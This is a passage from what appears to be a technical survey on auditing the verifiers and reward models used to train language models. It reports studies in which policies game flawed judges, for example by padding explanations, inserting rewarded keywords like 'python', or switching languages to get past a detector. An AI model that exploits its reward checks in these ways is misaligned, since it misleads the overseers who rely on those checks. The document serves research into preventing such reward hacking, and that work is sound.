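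*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) measures verifiers by their selection error, the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two outputs. The measure includes only pairs whose true scores differ and counts a tie as half an error. Calculated this way, Qwen3-14B's selection error is 31%. If a judge only accepts or rejects, and its errors on the two outputs are independent, its selection error is the average of its false-positive and false-negative rates. A judge that accepts 30% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones therefore has a selection error of 20%, as does one that accepts 10% of bad outputs and rejects 30% of good ones.

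Arunkumar and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap, the average of the verifier's score minus the true score. A verifier is optimistic if its gap is positive and pessimistic if it is negative. If half of the outputs are good, the judge that accepts 30% of bad outputs and rejects 10% of good ones has a signed gap of +0.10, and the judge with those two rates swapped has a gap of −0.10. The signed gap does not measure how well a verifier ranks outputs, and it can be zero even when the verifier makes large errors, because they can cancel out.

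To test these measures, Arunkumar and colleagues needed a task with an exactly computable true score. They used programs that allow or block an action according to ten features, such as the user's role. A 4-billion-parameter policy had to explain each decision by citing the features that caused it, and an exact algorithm checked the citations. The policy scored 0.731 before training. The researchers then trained copies of it for 150 steps on the exact score or on one of several flawed ones. Two numbers in the last column mean two runs:

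| Reward | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| Treats some related features as the same | 0.030 | 0.844, 0.806 |
| LLM judge | 0.090 | 0.865 |
| Ignores irrelevant citations | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| Misreads 15% of features at random | 0.143 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Checks only whether the cited features suffice for the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
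| Checks only whether the decision is right | 0.504 | 0.714 |

Policies trained on rewards with a selection error below 0.1 improved, and the others ended up worse than they started. The two rewards that failed to detect irrelevant citations were optimistic, and policies trained on them learned to pad their explanations with extra features. The randomly wrong reward was pessimistic, and training on it did similar damage but did not lead to padding.

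The last row breaks the pattern, with by far the highest selection error but a smaller loss than the three rows above it. The policy nearly always stated the right decision, so all outputs in a group usually got the full reward, which made every advantage zero. The policy learned nothing in 137 of the 150 steps. A reward that doesn't rank outputs usefully does little direct harm if it produces no updates.

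The LLM judge's signed gap depended heavily on the sample. The gap was −0.067 on the audit's specially written explanations, but the judge gave the policy's own first outputs an average of 0.884 when their true average was 0.731. An auditor who had looked only at those outputs would have expected the policy to exploit the judge, as the researchers did at first. The judge's low selection error predicted the result of training better, though in only one run.

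The damage was smaller in a second implementation. Compared with training on the exact score, rewarding explanations for sufficient features lowered the true score by 0.218 points in the original runs, but by only 0.017 to 0.096 points in ten new ones. The drop was statistically clear in seven of the ten. The experiment therefore supports using selection error to identify risky rewards, at least for small models on this task, but not to predict how much accuracy a run will lose.

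### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

An accurate reward model can train a model slowly if its scores are nearly equal, and neither selection error nor pair accuracy shows this. Suppose two reward models both rank a good output above a bad one. The first scores them 0.9 and 0.1, and the second scores them 0.51 and 0.50. If the training method uses each score's difference from the group average as its advantage, the advantages are ±0.4 with the first model and ±0.005 with the second, so the second produces an update 80 times weaker.

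Razin and colleagues measure reward variance, the variance of a reward model's scores across the policy's outputs to the same prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such outputs. They prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance to the power of −1/3. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Low variance makes the gradient small, and the proof shows that it also keeps the gradient from growing quickly. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as in the scores used in training.

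Their main experiment trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with six reward models. Real human preferences would have cost too much, so ArmoRM, a strong reward model, supplied the "true" reward. Five of the reward models learned from different mixtures of the policy's own outputs and outputs from UltraFeedback, a public dataset. For the sixth, the researchers took ArmoRM's scores and moved them closer together without changing their order. The table shows three of the six and ArmoRM itself:

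| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM with compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training on some reward models that misranked a third of the policy's output pairs. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), one of the less accurate models raised it more than ArmoRM's own scores did. It lost this advantage in longer training, because with an inaccurate reward model the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

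After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful, because there were only a handful of reward models and the researchers had built one of them to be perfectly accurate but to train the policy slowly.

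The effect also depends on the training method. The experiment used RLOO, which compares each output's reward with the average of the others but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. GRPO usually does divide by it, which cancels any uniform shrinking of the scores. Low variance can still hurt GRPO when rounding turns small differences into ties, or when the judge's random noise is larger than the differences that remain. An auditor comparing reward models has to put their scores on a common scale first, because doubling every score quadruples the variance.

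High variance does not guarantee good training either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models. One, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise accordingly. The best of the four reward models differed from policy to policy, so a ranking from one policy may not hold for another.

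### Benchmark scores and trained policies

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest comparison of benchmark scores with later results. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts on subjects such as factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. For most prompts, a reward model must score the one good output above three bad ones, so random guessing is right 25% of the time.

RewardBench 2 scores predicted reward models' results in best-of-N sampling well. Malik and colleagues had the language model Tulu 3 8B SFT write 16 responses to each prompt from seven other benchmarks, and each of 113 reward models selected the response it scored highest. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they selected.

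The benchmark was much less useful for predicting the results of RLHF. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy with 17 reward models, using PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy started with an average of 54.1 on nine benchmarks. Reward models that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all raised that average to around 60, as long as they matched the policy's training set-up.

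PPO results dropped sharply when the reward model and the policy had different lineages. The policy and some of the reward models came from Tulu, a series of models built on Llama 3.1, while other reward models started from Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1. Several of the reward models built on Meta's version were among the best on RewardBench 2, but they often failed to improve the policy. Results also fell when the reward model was trained on different prompts from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues advise teams to apply the recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own model instead of using the finished reward model.

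With only 17 reward models, their comparison can't show exactly why lineage matters. They also reported each run's best checkpoint, a saved version of the policy from partway through training, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would still look good.

Using a score for best-of-N sampling differs from training on it partly because best-of-N picks from outputs that the policy wrote without any influence from the score. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, points out that errors tend to average out in that case, whereas training pushes the policy toward them.

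Gupta and Joshi cite other cases in which accuracy on a fixed test set was a weak predictor of training results. The learned verifier xVerify classified answers far more accurately than Math-Verify, a rule-based checker, but using it as the reward improved the policy by only 0.8 points more than using Math-Verify did. One possible reason is that the policy rarely writes many of the answers Math-Verify misjudges, so correcting them changes few rewards. In another study, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate than specialised reward models on the original RewardBench but trained better policies.

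Accuracy still separates very poor verifiers from good ones. In a third study that Gupta and Joshi review, training with judges that were at most 81% accurate made the policy worse, while judges that were at least 92% accurate improved it. A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy is not a good reason to choose between verifiers that are already fairly accurate.

### Does calibration matter?

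A judge is calibrated if its scores match the share of outputs that are correct. For example, 90% of the outputs it scores 0.9 should be correct. Expected calibration error measures how far the scores are from this match. The auditor sorts outputs into bins by score, finds the difference between the average score and the share correct in each bin, and averages these differences, weighting each bin by the number of outputs in it. If a bin has an average score of 0.9 but only 60% of its outputs are correct, the difference is 0.3.

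Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, argue that calibration matters for training. They compared two reward models for software repair that raised the success rate by similar amounts in best-of-N sampling, 4.7 and 4.5 points. Training improved steadily with the first model as the reward but collapsed with the second. The first model had about a third of the second's calibration error and a higher AUC, the probability that a correct output gets a higher score than an incorrect one.

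The comparison shows again that best-of-N results can fail to reveal a serious problem, but it doesn't isolate the effect of calibration. The two reward models' AUCs differed by 0.095, which could explain the collapse by itself, and the models also learned from different data. The AUC is hard to interpret too, because Shum and colleagues calculated it over outputs to all tasks together, so, like overall correlation, it partly reflects how well the reward model recognises easy tasks.

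Calibrated scores do not always produce the same average update as correct labels, contrary to a mathematical argument that Shum and colleagues also offer. If half of the outputs for every prompt are correct, a judge that gives every output 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, but training on its scores teaches the model nothing.

Order-preserving calibration also does little to improve a judge's ranking. When Landesberg applied it to the five judges, the overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, but recovery fell by 0.3 points. Calibration is more likely to matter when a team adds the judge's score to another reward. Shum and colleagues' best policy received the reward model's score, plus 1 if its patch passed the tests, so the size of the score determined how much it counted relative to the test result.

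### Choosing the figures to report

No single figure covers ranking, ties, the spread of scores and the direction of errors, so an audit for training needs several, calculated on the policy's own outputs:

| Measure | Useful for | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Overall correlation or agreement | Comparing average quality across many prompts | How the judge ranks outputs to the same prompt |
| Within-prompt correlation | Checking whether scores follow quality inside the groups that GRPO compares | Prompts on which the judge fails, if it does well on most others |
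| Recovery | Choosing a judge for best-of-N sampling | The ranking below the top output |
| Pair accuracy or selection error | Finding out how often the judge favours the worse output | How far apart the scores are |
| Signed gap | Seeing whether the judge overrates or underrates outputs | Ranking, and errors that cancel |
| Reward variance | Checking whether the scores differ enough to teach the policy | Whether the better outputs get the higher scores |
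| Calibration error | Combining the score with another reward | Ranking, and scores that are all the same |

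## Predicting what training will do with a judge's errors

Two judges with the same error rates can affect a policy very differently. The effect depends mostly on whether the policy can learn to produce the outputs the judge gets wrong, and an auditor can partly find this out before training starts.

An error is random if its probability depends only on whether the output is good or bad. If a judge wrongly accepts one bad output in five, whatever the output contains, the policy can't raise that rate by writing differently. An error is systematic if its probability depends on something else in the prompt or output, such as a keyword or a format. The policy can then learn to use the keyword or avoid the format, so the judge's error rates change during training. The repeated verdicts described earlier suggest that many of real judges' errors are systematic.

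### Random errors and the Youden index

With random errors, two numbers describe everything the verifier does. Let the true reward be 1 for a good output and 0 for a bad one. A bad output earns the reward only if the verifier wrongly accepts it, so its expected reward is the false-positive rate (FPR). A good output earns the reward unless the verifier wrongly rejects it, so its expected reward is one minus the false-negative rate (FNR). The difference between the two is 1 − FNR − FPR, which is the Youden index J. One line covers both cases:

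E[observed reward | true reward] = FPR + J × true reward.

The FPR term is the same for every output. It raises the group's mean as much as it raises each reward, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the mean. What remains is the correct difference multiplied by J. The table shows this for groups in which half of the outputs are good:

| FPR | FNR | J | Expected reward, good output | Expected reward, bad output | Good output's lead over the group mean |
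|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1 | 1.0 | 0.0 | +0.5 |
| 30% | 10% | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 70% | 50% | −0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 | −0.1 |

As J falls, each training step improves the policy less. When J is zero, the verifier accepts good and bad outputs equally often, so its rewards contain no information about quality. When J is below zero, it accepts bad outputs more often than good ones, and training makes bad outputs more probable on average.

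GRPO usually also divides by the group's standard deviation, which the judge's errors change too. In a large group where half the outputs are good, that change hardly matters. With a J of 0.6, the gap between the average advantages of good and bad outputs shrinks to 61% of what it would be with an error-free judge. But if only one output in ten is good, the gap shrinks to 38%, because the wrongly accepted outputs increase the standard deviation. The same judge therefore slows learning more on hard prompts.

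Gupta and Joshi report that Rad and colleagues' code-generation experiments agreed with the predicted direction of learning. However, J did not fully determine the results. At a J of 0.3, a policy scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean rewards. Slower learning can also become a permanent loss if the training method penalises the policy for moving away from its starting point. That penalty can balance the weakened reward before the policy reaches its best level, and then more steps won't help.

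One well-known result seems to contradict the formula. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on a math benchmark from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the explanation. The benchmark may have been in the Qwen model's training data, or the training algorithm may have amplified behaviors that already worked. Either way, a rising benchmark score doesn't prove that the judge's rewards were informative.

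### How much random noise training tolerated

*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* tested how much verifier error training can tolerate by corrupting unit test results. Qwen3 8B trained on 374 short Python problems, writing a group of 16 programs for each. With a chosen probability, the training code reversed every test result in a group, which flips the sign of every advantage. If this happens to 20% of groups, the expected advantage is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 of the normal one, which matches a J of 0.6.

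Without noise, the policy averaged 0.890 in two late evaluations on 90 other problems. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average stayed within 1 point of that. It was 1.4 points lower at 25% and 2.0 points lower at 30%. Measured by each run's best score, the loss was about 8 points at 40% and 30 points at 50%. Even at 50%, where J is zero, the policy's best score was 0.599, compared with 0.487 before training, partly because the noise did not change the penalty for programs without a proper code block.

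These results don't establish that 20% noise is safe. The 95% interval for the difference at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, and it doesn't include the uncertainty from using only 90 problems. The training code also drew new noise each time a problem came up in training, but a real judge might get the same problem wrong every time.

Reversing whole groups is also an unusually mild kind of noise, because it either keeps a group's ranking intact or reverses all of it. At a rate of 10%, it lowered the best score from 0.900 to 0.891, while reversing the results of individual programs lowered it to 0.864 and reversing single test results lowered it to 0.854. The two finer kinds of noise had only two runs each, but they corrupt the comparisons within a group, and a judge that scores outputs one at a time can do the same.

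In the run with the 4-billion-parameter judge described earlier, by contrast, the policy reached its best test score after about 40 steps and then declined to 0.652, while the judge's rewards kept rising. Random errors with a positive J would not normally produce that pattern. The judge scored training problems and the tests scored other problems, so the comparison doesn't show whether the policy exploited anything or, if it did, what.

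### Delay, plateau and collapse

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, compared random and systematic errors on a task with exact answers. The policies, Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, had to add and subtract decimal numbers, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. The researchers took a correct checker, gave it one artificial flaw at a time, and trained each policy for 500 steps with a variant of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of answers that were correct on 500 new problems:

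| Verifier used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| Correct verifier | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts 50% of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects 50% of right answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects right answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
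| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

Random errors and the format rule mostly delayed learning, though when half of its right answers were rejected, OLMo had not fully caught up after 500 steps. Accepting near misses or "Certainly" led to a plateau, and accepting "python" led to collapse. The 85.6% and 0.6% for Qwen come from separate runs that started from the same model. That model was right 20.6% of the time before training, so training with the flawed verifier destroyed an ability it already had.

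The initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. One comparison halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, leaving only those above or only those below the right answer. The narrower rule accepted fewer wrong answers at the start but did more damage, especially to OLMo. One-sided errors probably push the policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

False negatives were less harmful, even when they were very common. One verifier rejected every right answer written in English, so at first almost nothing earned a reward. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both policies could avoid the error and still give right answers, whereas the policy in Yue and Vance's experiment avoided wrongful rejections by declining to answer. An auditor should therefore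 check what else a policy can do when the judge wrongly rejects its work.

### Why one keyword did more harm than another

When the verifier rewarded a word, the policy learned a way of answering along with it. Policies trained to write "Certainly" put it at the start and then usually solved the problem properly. Soon nearly every output earned the reward, whether right or wrong, and learning stopped. Policies trained to write "python" produced text that looked like a program, followed by an invented result.

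Egashira and colleagues measure this with the conditional advantage of a pattern. They calculate each output's advantage using the true rewards, then average over the outputs that contain the pattern. The result is positive if those outputs are better than the others in their groups. The researchers then trained OLMo against verifiers that accepted any output containing a particular three-word phrase, with one run for each of about 60 phrases. Four of them illustrate the results:

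| Phrase the verifier accepts | Share of outputs before training | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases that usually accompany good answers made training plateau, whether they were common or rare. A common phrase from poor answers was disastrous. With "reason step by", the policy ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. A rare phrase from poor answers tended to disappear because good answers without it kept earning rewards. Training then went almost as well as with a correct verifier.

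The outcome therefore depends as much on the policy as on the verifier. The instruction-tuned model Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so the rule that ruined both base models had no effect on it. But when the verifier accepted near misses, this model collapsed at every tolerance tested except the smallest, whereas the base models had only plateaued. How reliably the verifier makes an error also matters, since the policies did not exploit "python" when the verifier accepted it only half of the time.

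The main patterns held across three random seeds and in a 250-step check with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. However, all of these experiments used arithmetic and judges with simple artificial flaws, and a real judge may have many flaws that interact.

Gupta and Joshi conclude that the structure of errors matters more than their rate. They compare the studies in their survey using Egashira and colleagues' distinction between random and systematic errors. Errors that a policy can learn to trigger lead to plateaus or collapse, while random errors mostly delay learning. A policy can't control some systematic errors, such as a wrong answer key for certain questions. In one study, wrong keys taken from the model's own mistakes lowered average accuracy on five math benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the keys were wrong, and by 9.8 points when all of them were. Zhang's leaky tests belong to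 the same group and also did little damage. The error rate still affects the size of the loss, but an auditor has to identify the type of error first.

### Exposure

A policy can exploit a flaw only if it sometimes writes the flawed output and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues combine the two conditions in a single number, exposure:

exposure = outputs per step × share of outputs with the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

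This is the number of rewards the flaw earns per step at the start of training. Suppose a policy writes 256 outputs per step, and an audit finds two flaws:

| | Flaw A: a bare claim to have solved the problem | Flaw B: an evasive answer that restates the question |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the policy's outputs | 0.5% | 3% |
| Share that the judge accepts | 90% | 40% |
| Exposure | 256 × 0.005 × 0.90 = 1.2 | 256 × 0.03 × 0.40 = 3.1 |

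Training will probably reinforce flaw B before flaw A, because flaw B earns almost three times as many rewards per step. An auditor who tested only the judge would worry about flaw A instead, because the judge accepts it more than twice as often.

Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy writes each flaw by drawing 4,000 outputs for each combination of starting policy and prompt set, about 5% as many as a training run produces. Programs recognised the flaws, so the outputs needed no hand labelling. A flaw that appears in none of the 4,000 outputs has an exposure of at most about 0.19, even if the judge accepts it every time.

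### Testing exposure in 36 runs

Lyu and colleagues tested the idea with seven judges and the 14 kinds of content-free or evasive answers described earlier. Their policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, rarely wrote such answers on its own. Their combined exposure would have been below 0.03 even with a judge that accepted all of them. The researchers therefore fine-tuned the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with about a quarter replaced by flawed ones. Each kind of flaw made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares among the kinds across three versions of the policy. This made how often the policy wrote a flaw independent of how readily a judge accepted it, so the two effects can be separated.

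The 36 main runs lasted 300 steps each. They comprised 24 runs with four judges, nine with three judges held back for testing, and three without seeding. The researchers counted a flaw as exploited when its share of evaluation outputs that were wrong but accepted rose by at least 5 points in two consecutive evaluations. This happened in 12 runs. The last column of the table gives the probability that an exploited flaw had a higher score than an unexploited one in the 24 runs with the first four judges:

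| Score calculated before training | Runs in which the first exploited flaw had the highest score | Exploited flaws score higher than others |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 | 0.974 |
| Judge's false-positive rate for the flaw | 6 of 12 | 0.937 |
| How often the policy writes the flaw | 2 of 12 | 0.847 |

The false-positive rate alone separated dangerous flaws from harmless ones nearly as well as exposure did, but exposure was much better at predicting which flaw the policy would exploit first. In five of the 12 runs, the flaw exploited first had neither the highest false-positive rate nor the highest frequency.

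The 12 runs started from only three versions of the policy, so they are not 12 independent tests. The six runs with two seeded flaws, mentioned earlier, are more convincing because each had its own starting policy and much less seeding. The researchers paired the flaws so that the one with higher exposure had either a lower false-positive rate or a lower frequency. In all six runs, the policy exploited the higher-exposure flaw first.

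Exposure also roughly predicted when exploitation would begin. In the main runs, the starting step was about 280 divided by the exposure. This formula gives about step 90 for flaw B and step 240 for flaw A if each were the only flaw. The 90% window runs from about half to almost twice the predicted step. In all six runs with two flaws, exploitation began early but within this window, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

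Four more runs simulated a repair by automatically rejecting outputs with one particular flaw. Exposure predicted which flaw the policy would exploit first in three of them, and the false-positive rate predicted it in none. In two of the runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that the policy had originally exploited first. The policy exploited another flaw instead, only 10 steps later than in the original run in one case and 20 steps later in the other. A team that repairs only the most obvious flaw may therefore gain little time.

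### Why hard prompts matter

The policy exploited a flaw in 12 of the 21 seeded runs on hard prompts and in none of the 12 on easy ones. As explained earlier, an accepted answer gets a larger advantage when the judge accepts few others in the group. There is a second reason. A flaw gains from training only if the judge accepts it more often than it accepts the policy's other outputs. In a large group, the flaw's average advantage is

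(a − q) / √(q(1 − q)),

where a is the share of flawed outputs that the judge accepts and q is the share of all outputs that it accepts.

The judge accepts outputs with flaw B 40% of the time. On hard prompts, where the judge accepts about 20% of all outputs, the flaw's average advantage is 0.2/0.4 = +0.5. On easy prompts, where the judge accepts about 65%, the flaw's average advantage is −0.25/0.48 = −0.52, so training discourages it. Flaw A's average advantage is positive on both, at 1.75 on hard prompts and 0.52 on easy ones.

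This also explains the failed prediction in the repair runs. The flaw with the highest remaining exposure had an acceptance rate of 30%, barely above the 26% for all outputs, and the policy never exploited it. Multiplying the average advantage by the flaw's frequency gives a score that takes this into account. In the 24 runs with the first four judges, this score separated exploited from unexploited flaws slightly better than exposure did (0.993 against 0.974), but it was also wrong about the flaw in the repair runs. An auditor should calculate both scores separately for hard and easy prompts, since an average over all prompts could hide the dangerous ones.

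### What happens after the first exploit

Exposure describes the policy at the start of training, so it can't reliably predict which flaw the policy will exploit later. In six of the 46 runs, the policy exploited a second flaw after the first. Each time, the judge accepted the second flaw more often than the first.

The formula for the average advantage shows why. Once most outputs in a group have flaw B, the judge accepts about 40% of the group, so another output with flaw B no longer has an advantage. An output with flaw A, which the judge accepts 90% of the time, now has a large one. If the policy still produces flaw A occasionally, that flaw can take over. In one of the two-flaw runs, the policy had stopped producing the flaw with the higher acceptance rate, and the other flaw remained dominant. In three others, the flaw with the higher acceptance rate had replaced the other by step 300,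 although its exposure before training was only 0.9 to 1.5. An auditor should therefore keep flaws with high acceptance rates on the list even if their exposure is low.

### Seven flawed verifiers and one exact score

Lyu and colleagues studied flaws that they could list in advance. Arunkumar and colleagues instead asked whether general measurements of a verifier predict how training will go wrong. For the task described earlier, in which a policy explains why a program allowed or blocked an action, they built seven kinds of flawed verifier, each with a defect in one part of the scoring. They measured selection error and the signed gap on 60 cases before training, without using the policy. The training runs then showed four patterns:

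| Pattern | Verifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | Ignores irrelevant citations (two kinds) | Policies cited more features, and the verifiers scored them 0.94 and 0.97 when the true scores were 0.67 and 0.69 |
| Saturation | Checks only whether the decision is right | Nearly all outputs earned the full reward, so most steps taught nothing |
| Dilution | Misreads 15% or 30% of features at random | True scores fell from 0.73 to between 0.64 and 0.68 |
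| No harm | Merges related features, uses outdated rules, or is an LLM judge | True scores rose to between 0.81 and 0.88, close to those with the exact reward (0.84 and 0.91) |

A check for long outputs would have missed the padding, because the explanations became shorter overall even as they cited more features, up to eight in a case that three decided. A verifier with outdated rules can be wrong often and still do little harm. Without one important rule, the verifier got 10% of decisions wrong, but its selection error was only 0.042 because it still ranked most explanations correctly.

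Arunkumar and colleagues also fitted a formula for the damage, meaning how much lower the true score ends up than after training on the exact score:

damage ≈ b × selection error × share of steps with a useful update.

The constant b was 1.81 for verifiers that overrate outputs and 0.77 for those that underrate them. With a selection error of 0.2 and useful updates on 60% of steps, the formula predicts a loss of 0.22 in the first case and 0.09 in the second. The difference makes sense because a policy can learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates, whereas underrating mostly leaves good outputs unrewarded. But the researchers fitted the formula after these runs finished, so its close fit is not evidence that it can predict new ones.

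The second implementation used different software and hardware and added a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, but showed the same broad patterns. Every policy whose verifier checked only whether the cited features were sufficient padded its explanations, the decision-only verifier saturated, and overrating was more harmful than underrating. The damage was smaller, however. With b at about 0.57 and 0.18, the same two verifiers would cause losses of only 0.07 and 0.02, and the original formula would have overestimated the damage by a factor of three or more.

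None of the explanations the researchers tested, including numerical precision and the number of trainable parameters, accounted for this difference. They found that the same verifier could do more damage to a better starting policy. Extra fine-tuning raised Phi's initial score from 0.67 to 0.76, and the damage rose from 0.02, which was within the margin of error, to 0.09. Saturated runs were also less predictable than the table suggests. One in the second implementation lost 0.09, as much as the padding run it was compared with, while the verifier's scores stayed nearly perfect.

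### Small models and short runs

A pre-training audit is more reliable for rejecting a judge than for approving one. High exposure on hard prompts is a good reason to repair or replace the judge, as is high selection error combined with a tendency to overrate outputs. Neither measure shows how much accuracy a run will lose.

Low exposure is weaker evidence, partly because the experiments were short. The rule that exploitation begins at about step 280 divided by the exposure implies that, at an exposure of 0.03, exploitation would begin around step 10,000. That extends the rule far beyond its data, but it suggests that 300 steps without exploitation are little evidence that a run many times longer will avoid it. A flaw that is too rare to matter at first may also become common for other reasons, such as fine-tuning on new data.

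An audit can measure exposure only for flaws that someone has thought of. Newer judges may have fewer of the crude flaws. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.8-27B, released in 2026, accepted each of the 14 content-free or evasive answers on at most 1.5% of problems. But a stronger policy could find wrong answers that look like real work and that the judge accepts, and no list of known patterns would include them. There is also little evidence yet on how well these predictions hold for large policies that work for hours with tools. The policies in the main experiments had at most 9 billion parameters, and 44 of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey that trained a policy used a Qwen model, mostly on mathematics.

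## Auditing while training runs

An audit before training measures a judge's error rates on the untrained policy's outputs. Training changes those outputs, so the measured rates can soon be out of date. In Wang's runs, the 7-billion-parameter judge's false-positive rate roughly tripled within 150 steps. The change was faster in Egashira and colleagues' runs, where the verifier that accepted near misses in arithmetic was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50 of 500.

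Error rates can also fall. For the verifier that rejected answers in English, the false-negative rate started close to 100% but dropped quickly once the policies learned to get around the rule.

A judge's error rates can change during training even if the policy doesn't exploit the judge. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers that wrongly rejected 49% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of the correct answers to the easiest quarter. A team that switched to harder prompts partway through training would raise this verifier's false-negative rate without changing the verifier. Gupta and Joshi treat this drift as a hypothesis for verifiers with reference answers, because most of the evidence comes from verifiers without them.

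### Why the training record is not enough

A training run records every prompt, output and reward, so a team might hope to find the judge's errors in its own logs. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that nobody can do this reliably without outside information. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automated check supplies the reward.)

Suppose a verifier accepts 600 of 1,000 answers, and either all 600 are correct or 200 of them are wrong. The verifier gives the same rewards in both cases, so the training code makes the same update, the policy writes the same next answers, and the verifier gives those the same scores. The logs are therefore identical at every step. An alarm based on them either goes off in both cases, which is a false alarm if all 600 answers are correct, or stays silent in both, which misses the problem if 200 are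 wrong.

Moya and colleagues prove two further limits in the same way. First, a team that knows some accepted answers are wrong still can't reliably tell which. Second, no adjustment based only on the logs can guarantee fewer wrong accepted answers without also losing correct ones, because swapping the labels "correct" and "wrong" among the accepted answers leaves the logs unchanged. The second limit applies to the common penalty for moving too far from the starting policy, since that penalty uses no information about correctness.

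The proofs assume that the verifier stays fixed and accepts every correct answer, and that neither the training code nor the monitor has any other information about correctness. Allowing the verifier to reject some correct answers doesn't remove the limits. The results rule out a method that works whatever the right answers are, but a monitor can still work on a particular task by using knowledge of the task that the rewards don't contain. For example, someone who knows that a program must not overwrite its own test file can search the logs for programs that do.

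A rising reward doesn't guarantee that answers are improving either. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 50% to 80%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 20% to 60%. The share of all answers that are both accepted and correct then falls from 40% to 32%. In a small simulation by Moya and colleagues, the change in accuracy depended on the share of accepted answers that were wrong at the start. Accuracy rose throughout when that share was 10%, rose and then fell when it was 30%, and fell from the beginning when it was 50%.

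### Using audited labels to change the update

Moya and colleagues also propose a way to use outside labels to correct training while it runs:

1. An auditor labels some of the outputs that the verifier has accepted.
2. The training code calculates which change to the policy's parameters would make the wrong ones less probable.
3. It removes the part of that change that would alter the overall acceptance rate.
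4. It adds the rest to the normal update, multiplied by a chosen strength.

The third step protects correct answers. Right and wrong answers often have much in common, so a change that suppresses wrong ones may suppress right ones too. If the correction doesn't affect the acceptance rate, every point it takes from accepted wrong answers goes to accepted correct ones. Suppose the normal update would raise acceptance by 1 point, with 0.7 points from wrong answers and 0.3 from correct ones. If the correction takes 0.9 points from wrong answers, accepted wrong answers fall by 0.2 points and accepted correct ones rise by 1.2.

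The correction has to be stronger than the verifier's push toward wrong answers, as it is in this example. The formal guarantee also assumes exact gradients and audits that cover every wrong answer the verifier accepts. Auditing only some of those answers can be enough if suppressing them also suppresses the rest.

To test the method, Moya and colleagues trained Qwen2-0.5B, a model with half a billion parameters, to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning. After 20 rounds of ordinary GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when the auditor checked every accepted answer, and 95.2% when the auditor checked a random quarter of them.

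The effect is large, but the task suited the method. It had one obvious exploit, which the researchers taught the policy before GRPO began, and the audit labels were always right.

### Which outputs to check

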